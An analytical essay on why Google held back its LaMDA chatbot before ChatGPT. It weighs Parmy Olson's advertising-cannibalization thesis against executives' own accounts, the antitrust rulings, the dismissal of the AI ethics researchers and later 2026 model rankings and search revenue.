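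On 5 August, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over and reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) lists other losses that summer, including John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and left for Anthropic. Reuters' sources added that some teams were moving out of DeepMind into the main company. These changes continue Olson's story of a laboratory that hoped for independence and kept losing it. The 2023 merger had looked like a gain in power for Hassabis, who ran the merged laboratory for a little over three years.

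Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. At first, only its own staff and selected cybersecurity partners had access. Oreskovic's *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (2026) included a report that some employees found the model better on benchmarks than in practice, especially at some coding tasks. Google said it was "inaccurate" that the model underperformed at coding. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index and scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

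The restriction lasted 13 days. On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers, and Oberoi (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* that paying subscribers could use it in AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google's search engine. By contrast, almost two years had passed between LaMDA's first announcement and Bard. Google's delays in 2026 no longer came from a reluctance to put its best chatbot next to its search results.

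The ranking has kept changing since. On 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Argon was eight points behind the leader. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place by one point, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November it was third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Later that month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, on professional tasks and judged it impressively improved "but still overrated" (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). In early December 2026, Google is one of the three leading developers, close behind the other two. A lead can last less than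 three weeks, so it is difficult to blame Google's present position on a decision it made before 2022.

The effect of OpenAI's early start is easier to look for among users, but it is shrinking there too. Dias cites Google's figure of more than a billion monthly users for the Gemini app in August 2026. He also cites Comscore's panel of American users, in which ChatGPT's share of the questions put to AI assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. The "potential financial disaster" that Olson thought ChatGPT could bring Google has not happened. Google's revenue from search and related services was $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 17% more than a year earlier and about 70% above the quarterly average for 2021.

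Dias, who has worked in search for 20 years, draws a gloomier conclusion from the same numbers. Google put its AI inside the results page, next to the ads, and he argues that this success leaves it with no motive to build an assistant that completes a whole task without showing a results page. He points out that Google was furthest behind in this area, and that it rents scarce chips to Anthropic while its own coding models don't have enough. His argument extends Olson's paradox to 2026 and has the same weakness, because the incentive is clear but there is no record of Google deciding to act on it. A month after Dias published his argument on 29 September, Gemini 4 Carbon came second on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

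## Other explanations and the evidence that separates them

Many of the people Olson quotes on Google's hesitation had left the company, some of them frustrated with it. Since 2023, people closer to the decisions have given their own reasons. Some say Google was being responsible. Others say its chatbots made too many mistakes for a company people trust for facts, or that nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. Most have given more than one reason, and several of their remarks support Olson at least as much as they contradict her.

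### What the participants have said

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. "Google has acted very responsibly," he wrote, according to a CNN report carried by WHDH. His praise contradicts Olson's judgement that the company mostly wanted to protect its reputation and market position. Within days he qualified it in remarks published by Fortune (2023), saying that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that it was legally obliged to serve its shareholders, which is "a very different thing" from serving everyone.

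By December 2025 Hinton's explanation was closer to Olson's. In Business Insider's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton says Google is 'beginning to overtake' OpenAI*, he recalled Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and took offline after it posted racist tweets. He said Google had a very good reputation and worried about damaging it in the same way. Hinton was a researcher and did not decide what Google released. But he gave the interview ahead of Google's announcement of a C$10 million gift towards a university chair in his name, so he had no obvious reason to choose the explanation less flattering to Google.

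Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, put more weight on errors. In *25 years at Google*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic, but that the models often made things up and sometimes said offensive things. He said a search engine should ideally be right every time, and the models were "not near that bar". He also admitted that Google had not appreciated how useful chatbots could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet or summarising a text.

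Dean said nothing about advertising, so his account contradicts Olson's on the motive. Olson says executives saw the chatbot as a threat to search, whereas Dean says they judged it as a search engine, found it a poor one, and overlooked its other uses. His account still supports her broader claim that success in search hindered Google.

Pichai's explanation is similar. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026, he said that Google had conceived the same product as ChatGPT in LaMDA, but that the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and the company could not have released it. He said Google also had a "search quality bias", which may have set its bar higher than OpenAI's. He rejected the idea that Google had left the transformer unused, saying that BERT and a later model, MUM, had brought some of the biggest improvements in search quality of that period. He added that in an alternative history,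 Google probably shipped its chatbot about nine months later. Pichai was chief executive throughout, so he has a strong reason to defend the delay.

Brin has been harsher, telling a Stanford audience in December 2025 that "we for sure messed up" (Brin, *Google Origins and AI Futures*) because Google had invested too little and had not taken the technology seriously enough eight years earlier. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him more fully, including his remark that the company was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things". That fear supports Olson's explanation. Brin's claim that Google underinvested is harder to reconcile with Pichai's account, although both men could be right if Google spent heavily on transformers for search and too little on chatbots.

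In an interview summarised in The Times of India's *Google AI CEO Demis Hassabi on how ChatGPT 'launch' in November 2022*, Hassabis said that the leading laboratories had "fairly equivalent systems" and that even OpenAI had not realised its research experiment would go viral. The low bets made by OpenAI's staff support his account. When Patel asked whether Google should have kept the transformer secret, Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see the size of the opportunity, and often saw it in what other companies were doing. This is somewhat at odds with Kaiser's story that Shazeer told Pichai early on that the transformer would replace search. By 2025 Shazeer was back at Google and may have been more forgiving of the company.

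The executives' surprise at the demand is consistent with Olson's argument. Fear of cannibalization could justify waiting only while a rival's success seemed unlikely, and their surprise suggests that it did seem unlikely. But the surprise also weakens her emphasis on size. If a company as small as OpenAI failed to predict the demand, bureaucracy is not needed to explain why Google also failed to predict it.

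Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis and DeepMind, suggests another cause. According to a review on LessWrong, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much models improve with size and fell behind for a while. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". A laboratory of any size could have made this scientific misjudgement, even with no advertising business to protect.

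### Was a chatbot ready before November 2022?

If LaMDA was unfit for release, Google's executives hardly needed a commercial reason to withhold it. The people who wanted to launch it say it was fit. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later moved to Google, called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT", as reported in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, and said he and others were desperate to ship it but couldn't. In *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Kantrowitz (2023) introduces an interview with Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, by describing the model as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better.

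Neither Suleyman nor Nemade is a neutral judge of a product he worked to promote, and Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft. Hassabis's remark about equivalent systems is more persuasive because it doesn't make Google look especially good. But none of the three cites a test in which the same people asked LaMDA and ChatGPT the same questions. In LaMDA's published results, about a quarter of its factual replies could not be traced to a known source, which gives Dean and Pichai a real basis for their doubts.

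Pichai also gave Cheeky Pint a technical reason, which was that Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's replies, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training teaches the chatbot to write replies that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used this method for ChatGPT, while LaMDA's designers had relied heavily on filtering its replies after it wrote them.

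DeepMind, another part of the company, had already used reinforcement learning to build Sparrow, a chatbot that could cite its sources. In early 2023, Hassabis told Time that DeepMind might release Sparrow that year as a private beta, a test for invited users, according to The Independent's *DeepMind’s AI chatbot can do things that ChatGPT cannot, CEO claims*. So Google had not blocked a finished product. But Sparrow shows that Google could have given LaMDA the missing training earlier if it had treated a public chatbot as urgent.

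Whether LaMDA was ready therefore depends on the standard. Google probably could have released it as an experiment with a warning about errors, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Neither company had a system that met the standard Dean described. Bard, which ran on LaMDA, opened to the public less than four months after ChatGPT. Google may have fixed the worst faults in that time, but the mistake in Bard's launch material suggests it also lowered its standard.

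### Did fear for the advertising business decide the matter?

Suleyman comes closest to confirming Olson's claim about revenue. In the remarks ITPro reported, he said about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" and listed their objections: LaMDA would never be safe, it would always make things up, and it would "undermine our search business". So people inside Google did raise the fear Olson describes. But Suleyman was summarising the views of colleagues in general, and he listed the threat to search as one of several objections without saying that it persuaded Pichai.

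Nemade told Kantrowitz that the main obstacles were worries about public relations and the memory of Tay. He also described other products his team had considered, including video-game characters with complex personalities and a bot that would phone people to get them out of awkward situations. Neither would have taken many searches from Google. If lost advertising had been the only objection, Google could have released products like these years before ChatGPT. It didn't, which suggests that fear of embarrassment, or the lack of a billion-dollar market, was enough to stop a launch. Olson's explanation includes both of these reasons, separately from cannibalization.

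The search antitrust case supports Olson's argument about market power. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying for default placement. He cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. He also treated the arrival of generative AI as an example of competition improving search, and noted that Google had accelerated Bard and announced it a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. This is close to Olson's argument that Google moved only when a rival forced it to. But the case was about Google's contracts, and neither this ruling nor the September 2025 ruling on remedies, which let Google keep its Chrome browser, decided why the company had held back LaMDA.

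Since then, Google has begun to do what Olson thought it was afraid to do. In a June 2026 column carried by Newsday, *Google's AI shift is causing a collective freak-out*, she described a redesign of search that will show people fewer links and more answers from Gemini, with ads inside the answers. She wrote that Google had "partly" dismantled "the click-a-link business that made it fabulously rich". She reported that some analysts warned of cannibalization, while others expected growth in cloud computing to make up for any loss. Sharan (2026), in *How Sam Altman fooled Sundar Pichai*, goes further, accusing Pichai of paying to make Google's own advertising obsolete. Google's search revenue was still growing strongly when he wrote that in May, so his forecast of ruin is premature at best.

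Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 gave the first group of analysts some support. On the earnings call, an analyst asked why searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years while search revenue growth had slowed. According to Davies (2026) in *the dumbass in the cloud*, Alphabet's finance chief attributed this partly to "lower monetization" in the search chatbot AI Mode. The executive added that tests of new ads there were promising and that Google was showing them to more users.

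So a chatbot that answers search questions did earn Google less than ordinary search, at least in late 2026. An executive who worried about this in 2021 was being reasonable. But people often have good reasons for a decision and make it for other ones, and the earnings can't show which reason Google's executives acted on. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why. Let A be the hypothesis that advertising decided the matter, Q the hypothesis that poor quality did, and E the low earnings of AI Mode. Then

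P(A | E) / P(Q | E) = [P(A) / P(Q)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | Q)]

The left side is the odds of A against Q once the earnings are known. The first bracket is the odds before, and the second is the probability of low earnings under A divided by their probability under Q. AI Mode's earnings in 2026 depend on how many ads Google shows there, what people ask and how often they click, not on what executives were thinking five years earlier. If low earnings had a probability of 0.8 under both hypotheses, the second bracket would be 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the odds would not change. The ratio may be slightly above 1, since executives are more likely to fear a loss that is real, but not by enough to settle the question. Minutes of a meeting in which executives rejected LaMDA because of lost ad revenue would be much stronger evidence, but none have come to light.

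The timing of Google's decisions is better evidence. Davies argues that a monopolist will make an investment that looks poor on its own if it protects existing profits. In his example, a company earning 100 will accept a fall to 90 if the alternative is a fall to 50. Before ChatGPT, Google could expect to keep something like the 100 by doing nothing. Afterwards, launching a chatbot meant 90 instead of 50. Protecting profits explains both the delay and the rush, while a fixed standard of quality cannot explain both. But worry about reputation can also explain both, because another chatbot that made mistakes was less of a scandal once millions of people were already using one.

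### Was the delay a safety measure?

Olson grants that Google's inertia protected the world from some of the technology's risks. This could be true whatever the executives wanted, because while LaMDA stayed inside the company, nobody outside could use it to produce misinformation or be misled by its errors.

Google said at the time that it was holding back for safety reasons. According to Mezha.Media, managers refused requests to open Meena to outsiders because it did not meet the company's AI safety and fairness standards. On 1 February 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Google spokesperson Lily Lin as saying the company was still testing its AI internally "to make sure it's helpful and safe". By then, a leaked memo had shown that Google had asked one of its AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Pichai announced Bard on 6 February.

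The speed of the change counts against safety as the main motive, but less than it seems to. Holding back a chatbot does less good once the public has another one, so even a sincerely cautious company might have changed its mind. Mallaby makes a similar point about the whole industry, writing that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" (quoted in the *Book review*). Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins (The Times of India). There is little reason to doubt him, but a company concerned mainly with safety would probably have followed ChatGPT with a slow, limited release. Google instead rushed to add generative AI to its largest products. Nemade was convinced that without OpenAI, Google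 would have kept holding the technology back, which contradicts Pichai's claim about nine months.

Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its AI ethics team, is also relevant. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper, now usually called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. They warned that such models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and write so fluently that readers may credit them with understanding. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She lost her job in December 2020, and Google dismissed Mitchell the following February. Olson told Hendrix that they lost their jobs a few months after the paper came out, but both had gone before it was presented at a conference in March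 2021.

Google disputes that it punished Gebru and Mitchell for the paper's conclusions. Dean, then head of AI research, told staff that the paper was submitted for internal review only a day before the conference's deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several demands, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and Google accepted her resignation. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Press reports said she had been searching her email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

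Even if Dean's version is entirely right, managers still objected to how a paper by Google's own employees described the risks of a technology the company was developing. That fits Olson's view that Google cared a great deal about its reputation, but it doesn't show that Google ignored the risks, since LaMDA's developers were working to reduce toxic and biased replies in the same period.

### How reviewers judged the explanation

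David Price, who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal, found Olson's reasons for Google's delay "convincing, if conventional" (Price, *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*). He summarised them as bureaucracy and the need to protect the search and advertising business, and noted that she also gives Alec Radford much of the credit for OpenAI's lead. "Conventional" is fair, because press reports had already described executives' concerns about releasing Google's chatbots, and business writers have long said that successful companies neglect inventions that threaten their main product. Olson's main addition is the testimony of the transformer's inventors and of Ramaswamy.

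Price's main complaint was that Olson dismisses people who fear large-scale harm from AI as cranks or cynics. This affects Olson's treatment of Google, because a writer who gives little weight to such dangers is less likely to believe that a company delayed a product because of them.

Hiltzik's *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, in the Los Angeles Times, praised Olson for chronicling a business battle while it was still going on, but said she wrote too little about the long history of exaggerated claims for AI. Hiltzik also wondered whether the technology might fizzle out, which it has not. His criticism has little bearing on her explanation of Google's delay.

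Price also noticed no sign that Olson asked Google for comment on her accusation that it went back on its promises to DeepMind. The book also lacks Pichai's side of his conversation with Shazeer. Pichai gave his explanation on Cheeky Pint 19 months after the book came out, and he didn't mention the conversation.
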